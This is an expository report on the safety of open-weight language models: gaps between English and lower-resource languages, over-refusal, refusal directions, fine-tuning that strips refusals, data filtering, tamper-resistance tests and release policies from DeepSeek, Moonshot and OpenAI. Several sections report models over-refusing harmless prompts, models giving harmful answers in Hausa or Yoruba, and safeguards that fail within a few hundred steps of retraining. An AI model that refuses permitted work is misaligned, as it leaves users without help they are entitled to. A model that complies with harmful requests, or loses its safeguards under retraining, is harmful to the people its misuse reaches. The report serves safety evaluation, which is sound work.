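The four-language average includes English, so the gap between English and the average of the other three languages is a third larger than the gap between English and the four-language average. For Qwen3-235B, the larger gap is about 0.09. The gaps between languages are still small compared with the differences between models. Mistral Large is consistent across languages mainly because it is unsafe in all of them.

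### Over-refusal varies as well

A model can achieve a low harmful-output rate by refusing almost anything that sounds risky. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5 were about equally safe in Neuwinger and colleagues' test, but GPT-OSS refused nine times as many harmless prompts. Both models probably refused fewer harmless prompts than reported, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

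Over-refusal can also make one language look safer than another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Arabic and Thai than in English on LinguaSafe, but it treated many harmless prompts in those languages as unsafe. In Dahir's test, Aya refused 34% of the harmless Somali requests.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* compared four open-weight models with copies altered to stop refusing, using 300 harmless but risky-sounding prompts in each of six languages. GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer in each pair. Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese than in English. Much of the loss came from answers that were less detailed or practical, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

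Users often got both weaker protection and less helpful answers in the same language. Qwen3-32B lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect in them.

Speakers of other languages don't always face more refusals than English speakers. *PowerBench* (2026) cites research that found no clear difference between English and African languages in how often models refuse harmless prompts. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.2 on 4,900 prompts about social groups in both English and Swahili, and the model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili.

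### Why the gap arises

Researchers have proposed four main causes.

The most obvious cause is the shortage of safety training data outside English. Dan and colleagues point out that the human preferences used in later training also come mostly from a few well-resourced languages. More data seems to help. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on multilingual safety examples, harmful output fell even in languages that weren't in the training data, which suggests that a language doesn't always need its own examples.

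A second proposed cause is that refusal carries over only partly between languages. When a model reads a harmful request, its internal state shifts in a characteristic direction that leads to a refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measures how much of that shift survives in another language. For Hausa, the calculation is:

retained share = (E · H) ÷ (E · E) × 100%

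E is the model's average internal state for harmful English prompts minus its average for harmless ones, and H is the same difference for Hausa prompts. Both are lists of numbers, and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. At 100%, harmful Hausa prompts would push the model toward refusal as strongly as English ones do, and at zero they wouldn't push it that way at all.

In Llama, the retained share was 27% for Swahili, 6% for Twi, −2% for Hausa and −7% for Amharic. In Mistral, the share for Swahili was −7%. Apart from Swahili in Llama, almost every combination of language and model was below 10%.

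*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) seems to contradict this. The study removed a refusal direction extracted from English prompts while models answered in other languages, and also tried directions extracted from three other languages. It concluded that the direction is shared, but limited the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model already refuses reliably. Prompts in Hausa or Amharic may seldom trigger this shared mechanism, as with the shared safety weights that Poppi and colleagues found.

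The third cause is weak understanding of the request. Dahir's harmless Somali prompts are good evidence for it, and so is *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 986 prompts in each of seven African languages. With GPT-3.5, an old closed model, refusals fell from 56% in English to 18% in the African languages, yet harmful answers stayed just below 40%. The share of answers that missed the point rose from 4% to 44%. Such misunderstandings were considerably more common in open models than in closed ones.

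Misunderstanding can't explain every gap, though. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful answers rose from 14% in English to 33% in the African languages, so it understood many of the requests well enough to help.

Part of the problem may come from how models split words into tokens. The four models in Dahir's study used an average of 2.2 to 2.5 tokens per Somali word, compared with 1.1 per English word. Gemma split Somali words the least and refused the most. But Aya, which split them the second least, refused the least, so splitting explains little by itself.

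The fourth proposed cause is that developers write their safety policies with English-speaking societies in mind. A model trained on such policies may fail to flag a local slur or a historical question that is sensitive in Kazakhstan. The high unsafe rates on Goloburda and colleagues' local questions fit this explanation. YandexGPT, made by a Russian company, gave unsafe answers to only 5% of the local questions in Russian, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. However, it often replied that it didn't know or told users to search the internet, and the graders counted such answers as safe.

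Local details in a prompt can make a model more or less safe. Akinode and colleagues found that models refused least when prompts referred to African places and institutions. Neuwinger and colleagues found that local names reduced harmful output for most models. But when only one version of a prompt caused a failure, it was the version with local names about 45% of the time.

The four causes overlap. A Hausa prompt may fail to trigger a refusal because the model never saw Hausa safety examples or because it barely understood the prompt, and measuring the model's internal state doesn't show which reason applies.

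### What the studies can't settle

The most detailed study of Somali used four models from 2024, each with at most nine billion parameters. Three ran in compressed form, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English. All four received an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", which may have had less effect on answers to Somali prompts.

Translated benchmarks can exaggerate the safety gap between languages. Developers may have trained their models on well-known English test prompts or close copies, but almost certainly not on new Somali translations. A high refusal rate in English could partly result from this training.

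Another weakness is that most of these studies relied mainly on one automated judge. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers label 1,500 answers and found that the judge's grades matched theirs less often in lower-resource languages. Neuwinger and colleagues checked a sample of grades with two other judge models, which confirmed the general pattern. They also had native or fluent speakers review prompts in 11 languages, but none of these was African or South Asian. The Yoruba and Hausa figures for Apertus 1.5 are good reason for concern, but native speakers should check them before anyone treats them as exact.

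Nearly all the results come from single requests. *PowerBench* mentions a 2026 study in which language significantly affected harmful output in longer conversations but not in single requests. Single-request tests may therefore miss part of the safety gap between languages.

### How far an English result carries over

In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, four models produced harmful output at almost the same rate in English, 0.2% or 0.3%, but at rates of 0.7%, 1.5%, 15.5% and 16.8% in Yoruba. Someone who saw only the English results couldn't have told which two models were safe for Yoruba speakers.

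Poor safety results in English don't reliably predict poor results in other languages either. Llama 3.3 gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the English prompts but only 0.4% of the Dutch ones.

Testing a few more languages helps but can still miss a large failure. Apertus 1.5 stayed below 1% in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian and Russian, which differ greatly in script and grammar. A provider that tested only those five and English would have missed the 11.1% in Hausa.

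An English result is therefore weak evidence about another language unless tests of the same model have already found only small gaps across many languages, including some with little training data. Qwen3.5 comes closest to this, with a rate of at most 1.2% in every language tested. For most other models, providers should treat any language without its own results as untested.

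## Choosing safeguards that remain after download

A provider that finds its model unsafe in Hausa can retrain it, put a filter in front of it or write a stricter licence. Only retraining changes the weights, so only retraining still works when someone runs the downloaded model without the filter and ignores the licence.

Safeguards in the weights differ in how well they survive further training. Training a model to refuse a request usually leaves the relevant information in the weights, so the model can give the answer once further training removes the refusal. If the model was never trained on that information, whoever modifies the model must also supply the information.

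The best safeguard depends on the harm. Better safety training in Hausa would protect ordinary users from bad health advice. To stop someone who can retrain the model from getting its help with a weapon, the provider has to limit what the model can do.

### Safety training in more languages

The most direct remedy for a language gap is to train the model on good answers to harmful requests in more languages. Such examples are scarce, but Neuwinger and colleagues produced them in bulk with the template method they also used to build their 60-language test.

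For training, the researchers started with 2,500 harmful English prompts, kept 500 for testing, and expanded the set to about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Many of these prompts are harmless but worded like harmful ones, to teach the models not to refuse a request just because it sounds risky. The researchers trained four small models, first on sample answers and then on pairs of each model's own answers, one better than the other.

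| Model | Harmful output (%), before → after | Harmless prompts refused (%), before → after | Maths score (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Harmful output fell below 3% in all four models, and it fell almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. But every model's maths score dropped, by 7 to 16 points, and Olmo refused seven times as many harmless prompts as before. A provider would have to decide whether these changes, taken together, leave Olmo's users better off.

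The same pipeline produced the training and test prompts, though from different English originals, so the table may overstate how well the method works. The results on outside tests are less impressive. On Aya Redteaming, all four models improved, but none had started much above 2%. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, which measures toxic text, two improved and two got worse.

### Editing a small part of the weights

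Retraining takes data and computing time. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, instead calculate a small correction to the weights directly. They find the few neurons (units inside the model) that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Then they look for a change that makes harmful prompts in Bengali, for example, affect those neurons the way English ones do. The change, ΔW, is the one that minimises:

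‖X·ΔW − D‖² + γ‖S·ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

- **X** holds the model's internal values for harmful prompts in the other language.
- **D** is the gap between how the chosen neurons respond to those prompts and how they respond to English ones.
- **S** holds the internal values for harmless prompts.
- **γ** and **λ** set the importance of the second and third terms.

The first term closes the gap with English, the second keeps answers to harmless prompts the same, and the third keeps the change small. Limiting the structure of ΔW also stops it from fitting quirks of the few examples used. A single calculation gives the solution, without a training run.

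Liang and colleagues tested the method with 313 harmful prompts per language. The table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helps, but it doesn't close the gap between languages. Qwen still gave unsafe answers to 19% of the Bengali prompts, compared with 1% of the English ones, and both Llama models got slightly worse in Hebrew. The edit did little harm to performance, at least for Qwen, whose multilingual maths score fell by less than half a point.

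The edit works better as a supplement. A multilingual training method called MPO cut Qwen's unsafe Bengali answers from 98 to 25, and adding the edit cut them to 11. These counts come from Qwen3Guard, an automated safety filter, so they exclude any harmful Bengali answers it missed.

### When a repair makes the model less safe

Another repair, training a model to copy a safer model's refusals, can make the trained model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models to imitate the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. All three models then gave more harmful answers than before on MultiJail, a test of 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages.

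| Model | Harmful output before (%) | After training on all answers (%) | After training on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's rise was small enough to be chance, but the other two were not. Gemma's rate averaged almost 20% over repeated training runs.

The researchers mainly blame the training data and the models' loss of earlier learning. A model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers as careful discussions of a sensitive subject rather than plain refusals. A small model trained on these answers may learn to discuss the subject without learning to do so carefully. When the researchers trained on plain refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before the training, but Gemma was still less safe. All three models also lost between 4 and 9 points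 on a maths test, whichever data the researchers used.

After training on data that included neither Swahili nor Javanese, Qwen gave fewer incoherent answers in these low-resource languages but more harmful ones. A provider that repairs a language gap should therefore repeat the whole safety test, including in languages it didn't target, and check the model's general abilities too.

None of these three methods is designed to withstand later modification. In experiments by Poppi and colleagues, harmful training in one language weakened safety in all the languages tested, which suggests that safety training in 44 languages could disappear about as easily as safety training in one.

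### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning about it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them they first removed documents related to biological threats from the data.

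The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a list. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, which were over 90% of the total.
2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

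O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and they found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas harmless training can weaken refusals.

However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool finds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could read the information without the model, so the model may add little. But a capable model might explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone.

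They also tried teaching models false biology, which didn't reliably help and often raised scores on the dangerous-knowledge test.

The test consisted of factual questions, which are easier than planning or carrying out an attack, and the models were small and not built to compete with the best of their size. Filtering is also better suited to harms that require rare knowledge, such as help with a pathogen, than to insults or bad health advice, which a model can learn to produce from ordinary text.

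### Filters may miss more in some languages

O'Brien and colleagues drew their search terms from a collection of biology papers and filtered a mainly English set of web pages. An English word list won't catch a Russian or Vietnamese document on the same subject unless the document includes English terms. The researchers mention the web's many languages as one reason filtering is difficult.

Consider a hypothetical training set with 10,000 hazardous documents in English and 2,000 in Russian. If a filter catches 99% of the English documents but only 60% of the Russian ones, 100 English and 800 Russian documents remain. Because knowledge carries over between languages, the model could learn from the Russian documents and answer in English. Weak filtering in one language can therefore undermine filtering in all of them.

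Filters can also remove too much. A word like "virus" appears in public-health leaflets as well as in papers on dangerous pathogens. Losing 8% of English documents probably does little harm, but an imprecise filter could delete much of the small amount of medical text in Hausa.

No provider could check a filter in every language of a model like Apertus. It makes sense to start with languages that have a large technical literature, since they probably contain most of the hazardous material. In each one, people who know the language and the subject should read samples of what the filter kept and what it removed. Testing the finished model for dangerous knowledge in the same languages would help catch what the filter missed.

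### Moonshot's removal of cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

As of August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details (O'Brien et al., 2025). Moonshot AI released more information in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and in the tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for success.

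For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material included. Moonshot's own test asks the model to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed vulnerability in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

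The removal had much less effect than O'Brien and colleagues' filter. One likely reason is that exploiting software depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, while facts about pathogens are easier to separate from the rest of biology. Another is that K3.1 Pro started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned, since it is a further-trained version of that model (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Maier notes that the released model is still substantially better than K3 at writing exploits.

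### What Moonshot's unpublished test can establish

Few developers publish a comparison with and without a safeguard, and Moonshot deserves credit for doing so. If the company ran the test fairly, the result is some evidence that removing the data made the model worse at these tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tasks, which Maier's account doesn't give. The two percentages would fit a test with only 21 tasks, where one version solved 19 and the other 17, and a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The same percentages would also fit a test with 200 tasks, and then the difference would be convincing.

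Outsiders can't check the result because they have neither the test nor the unfiltered version. Keeping an exploit test private is reasonable, but Moonshot could let an independent evaluator run the test on both versions confidentially. Suitable evaluators exist. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the British and American governments had already tested Kimi K3 on a separate exploit benchmark in July.

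The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated corporate networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, Kimi did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

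AISI's test shows that the model was still a very capable hacking tool after the removal. The test can't show how much the removal reduced this ability, because a fully trained model might have done even better. A provider can truthfully say it "reduced" a capability that is still dangerous, so readers need to know how much of it remains.

Moonshot does not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyberattack capability, and it defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need access to the model, for example to check old code that nobody reviews. These are serious arguments, and AISI's result is consistent with a lag of about five months between the June model and the publication of Kimi's weights. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and monitors its use, while nobody can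 do either for a downloaded copy of Kimi.

### Training meant to resist modification

Modification-resistant training is meant to make harmful retraining slow or ineffective. Some methods simulate harmful retraining during development and adjust the model's weights to withstand it. Circuit breaking, a related method, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects so that it can't reason about them properly.

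Researchers test how durable such a defence is by continuing to train the protected model on harmful material and measuring how quickly the dangerous ability returns. They count the training in steps, each a single adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite a long series of studies in which earlier defences failed within several hundred steps, many of them within a few dozen. One well-known method also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

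The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the other methods withstood. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, even when the further training was harmless, but it complemented filtering by making models worse at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. None of the defences, alone or together, held up against every combination of attacks the researchers tried.

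Ten thousand steps is a great improvement, but the test took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less computing time than the attacker imagined in OpenAI's gpt-oss study would have. A result like this is good evidence that a safeguard would withstand a hobbyist, but weak evidence that it would withstand a well-funded group.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's TamperTest could make it easier to compare defences. Providers that advertise modification resistance should report how many retraining steps the defence withstood, how much data was used, and how much the defence reduced the model's ordinary ability. They should also test it in more than one language. A defence trained only on English text might fail when someone retrains the model in Chinese, and the ability it suppressed could then return in English too.

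### Guard models, licences and staged release

A provider can offer further protection alongside the weights, but it depends on the user's cooperation.

A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests and answers and flags the harmful ones. Anyone who builds a service on open weights can add one, though it requires extra computation, adds a short delay and raises some false alarms. Someone who downloads the weights to get harmful answers won't install one.

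Guard models vary widely in how many languages they cover. Their developers list eight for Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, but listing a language doesn't guarantee accuracy in it. Like automated judges, guards can miss harmful answers in some languages, and they can also block harmless messages that mix languages.

A host could translate every message into English and filter the translation instead, but Liang and colleagues warn that translating can lose the harmful meaning. The host should test whichever guard it chooses on at least a hundred harmful and a hundred harmless messages in each language its customers use, including messages in dialect. Native speakers should check the results.

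Licences can forbid harmful uses or require whoever deploys the model to add safeguards. They work best on identifiable companies with something to lose. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Moonshot's licence for the Kimi K3 weights as restrictive. A licence cannot physically stop an anonymous user, but it gives the provider a legal basis for acting against a company that strips out the safeguards and sells the result. If the terms are too restrictive, however, the provider can lose the EU's open-source exemption.

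In a staged release, the provider first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. Until then, it can watch for misuse, correct weaknesses and block accounts, even if users don't cooperate. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that day that the weights would follow. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November. Less than two weeks is little time for outside testing, and AISI's results came out about a month after the weights. Staging helps only if someone tests the model in the interval and the provider is willing to postpone publishing the weights.

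### Which safeguards still work after download

| Safeguard | Effect on bare weights | Effect on a modified copy | Language coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual safety training | Can sharply reduce harmful output; may increase refusals of harmless requests and weaken maths | Easily lost, sometimes by accident | 44 languages in the template data, with gains in others too |
| Sparse weight editing | Moderate reduction in harmful output | Not designed to survive | Eight languages tested; Bengali still weak, Hebrew worse in two models |
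| Removing hazardous training data | Strong for biology facts in small models; modest for Kimi's cyber skills | The most durable so far, but the user can supply the missing information | Only as good as the filter in each language |
| Modification-resistant training | Suppresses some dangerous abilities; can harm ordinary ones | Earlier methods failed within hundreds of steps | Needs separate tests in several languages |
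| Guard model | None unless the user installs it | None unless the user installs it | From eight to 119 listed languages; accuracy varies |
| Licence | Deters identifiable companies | Same, if the provider can trace the copy | Applies in every language |
| Staged release | Allows fixes before publication; none afterwards | None | Covers the languages people test or use during the hosted stage |

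## Deciding whether the weights can be released

After testing a model and choosing its safeguards, a provider needs a rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to publish the weights. An absolute limit prohibits release if the model has certain capabilities, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. A comparative rule allows release if the model adds little to what people can already get.

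Under its policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones to decide how closely to examine it, then checks the more capable models against "red lines" for risks it considers unacceptable. This is sounder than comparison alone, but it leaves much to DeepSeek's own judgement.

### The case for each kind of rule

The argument for an absolute limit is that a cyberattack does the same damage whether the attacker used the first model capable of it or the tenth. The limit also does not change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. But someone has to decide where to set it, and there is little evidence about attacks that have never happened. A limit that is too strict would block models that give nobody any new ability.

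The argument for comparing a model with existing ones is that a provider controls only its own release. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects hardly anyone and deprives legitimate users of a useful tool. Comparison is also easier to carry out, because a provider can run the same test on two models without knowing how a score translates into harm.

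Kapoor and colleagues gave the comparative approach its best-known form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They measure a release's marginal risk, or the added danger from intentional misuse, against closed models and older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their analysis. Here they are applied to an invented example, a model that might help criminals write fraudulent emails to bank customers in Vietnamese:

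| Step | What the provider would ask |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Who would send the emails, to whom, and what would the model do for them? |
| Assess the existing risk | How well can criminals already do this with translation software or a closed chatbot? |
| Assess the existing defences | How many of these emails do spam filters and bank checks stop? |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Do people write more convincing emails with the model than with the tools they already have? |
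| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Can banks and email companies adapt their filters in time? |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | Which of these answers are guesses? |

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence of marginal risk to be weak for several kinds of misuse. They expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, so their finding is of little use for judging models released in late 2026. Their framework also sets no threshold for acceptable risk, as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out. A provider could complete all six steps, estimate that its model raises the risk by 5%, and still not know whether to release the weights.

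### DeepSeek's policy step by step

The fullest account of DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. **Separate the channels.** A model that DeepSeek clears for its website and API doesn't automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews.
2. **Test four areas of risk.** These are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. For an open release, they test without the service's guardrails.
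3. **Assign a level in each area.** The levels run from L1 to L3 and depend on how the model compares with two groups of reference models, one open-weight and one at the frontier.
4. **Estimate the risk.** DeepSeek records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and what the model contributes both by itself and cumulatively.
5. **Meet the conditions for the level.** The strictest apply at L3.
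6. **Explain the decision.** The model card, a document published with each model, must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy. It must also name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release.

| Level | How the model compares in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
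| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis showing a safety margin, documented internally; committee approval |

The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with that release. It can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability.

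DeepSeek's new AI ethics committee is the approving body. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. Members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

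### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek's judgement

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. This is the policy's most serious weakness, because the margin is the main reason to believe that an L3 release is safe. Outsiders may learn only that DeepSeek found one, and a general description in a model card wouldn't tell them whether the model was far from the red line or just short of it.

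At L2, DeepSeek has to consider a staged release but doesn't have to carry one out. Accounts of the policy differ on what the levels compare. 程 describes an L1 model as one with lower risk than the strongest open-weight model, while 刘 describes it as one with lower capability. These definitions can classify the same model differently, because a model might be slightly worse at deceiving people than the strongest open-weight model but much more inclined to do it. DeepSeek itself treats capability and inclination separately.

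The committee is not independent of the company. Some of its members come from the teams that build and sell the models, although DeepSeek keeps the staff who run safety evaluations separate from those who manage releases. 刘 doubts that companies will always follow their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. An outside member with a vote on L3 releases would be a modest but useful check.

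DeepSeek's policy sets minimum contents for a model card, but these don't include the languages used in testing. The company could therefore comply fully and still publish a card that leaves a Hindi speaker unable to tell whether anyone had tested the model in Hindi.

### How other providers decide

OpenAI came closer to using an absolute limit with gpt-oss, which it judged mainly by whether retrained copies reached its "High" level. DeepSeek's policy requires tests without guardrails, but the published accounts don't mention similar retraining.

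Moonshot defended Kimi K3.1 Pro mostly by arguing that it trailed closed models that had already been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's L1 instead compares a model with the strongest downloadable one. This standard is stricter because a model can trail the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download.

Meta and Mistral had disclosed much less by July 2025, when three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote *Beyond the Binary*. Meta had a safety framework but had not published an assessment of its latest open models under it, and the framework didn't commit the company to publishing one. Mistral had published a framework for moderating input, without further capability testing. Both companies may have improved their practices since.

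| Provider | Main basis for the decision | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, policy of December 2026 | Comparison first, then red lines at L2 and L3 | Reasons and results in the model card; not necessarily the safety margin |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | An absolute level, tested on retrained copies | The scores, but not the internal thresholds |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Comparison with closed models | Whether similar closed models were already public |
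| Meta, as of July 2025 | Its own framework | No published assessment of its latest open models |
| Mistral, as of July 2025 | No published capability rule | Its input moderation framework |

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which openness depends on how safe the provider has shown the model to be. Providers could share more capable models under the right conditions, but would withhold them or restrict access where there was a credible threat of misuse. DeepSeek's policy makes it easier to release a weaker model when a stronger one is already available, whereas under the tiered proposal the stronger model's existence wouldn't by itself be evidence that the weaker one was safe.

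The proposal also warns that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. This is an important objection to comparative rules, since the least careful provider can set the reference point for everyone else. The proposal focuses on advanced models and doesn't ask every provider for a full demonstration of safety. It notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others.

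### Comparing Kimi K3 with other models

In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI institutes showed how such a comparison works. Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to NIST, the institutes released their assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

They used two tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, with credit for partial progress. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The comparison included GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. The leading US models' average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier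 US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level on ExploitBench, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of task.

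These results would probably put Kimi K3 at L2 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's definitions, since it did better than the strongest open-weight model but was well below the frontier. The institutes didn't apply those levels or recommend for or against publishing the weights. Someone comparing Kimi K3 with the frontier could call its release cautious, but its ExploitBench score was about a third higher than the previous best among models people can download.

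The institutes measured the US models' capabilities with service-level safeguards turned off, but the public versions have them on. An attacker may therefore get much less from a closed model than the institutes did, while anyone can use an open model's full ability. Comparing open and closed models' test scores directly can make an open release look less significant than it is.

This evidence also has practical limits. The institutes called their results preliminary, and Kimi's hosting arrangements restricted them to a small selection of tests. Kimi succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The success therefore shows that Kimi could attack a small, weakly defended network once it was inside, but not that it could defeat a company with a competent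 security team.

Price matters to the comparison too, because a model that is no more capable than its competitors could still add to the risk by making attacks much cheaper. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run on the same simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

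### How small increases add up

Suppose that risk could be measured on a single scale, and that a rule allowed each new open model to exceed the riskiest existing one by 5%. Each release would look like a small step. After ten releases, though, the total could have risen by 63%:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

After 15 releases it could have more than doubled. OpenAI's researchers raised this objection to relying only on comparisons in their gpt-oss study.

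Moonshot's argument has a similar weakness. Requiring open models to stay a few months behind closed ones doesn't limit how dangerous open models become if closed ones keep improving. Defenders can use the lag to prepare, but it is getting shorter. AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

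DeepSeek's L1 doesn't allow this kind of steady increase by itself, since an L1 model has to be below the strongest open model in each area. But that limit rises when another company releases a stronger open model. Suppose DeepSeek's red line for cyberattacks corresponds to a score of 80, and the strongest open model scores 60. A DeepSeek model that scores 82 would need a red-line analysis, which it would fail. If another company then released an open model that scores 85, DeepSeek's model would be at L1, where the policy doesn't specifically require a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could still stop the release under its general rule against unacceptable risk, but it would have to decide to do so.

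Defenders of comparison can reasonably reply that refusing to publish the second model doesn't remove the first, and that a serious attacker would use the one that scores 85. The refusal would hurt legitimate users and might do almost nothing for safety.

This reply works best when the two models are interchangeable. If the second is cheaper, runs on ordinary hardware or is much better in Vietnamese, it may help people who couldn't use the first. The reply also doesn't justify the initial release of the model that scores 85. Its provider might argue that a competitor would have done the same three months later, but three months could be enough for defenders to fix many of the weaknesses the model can exploit.

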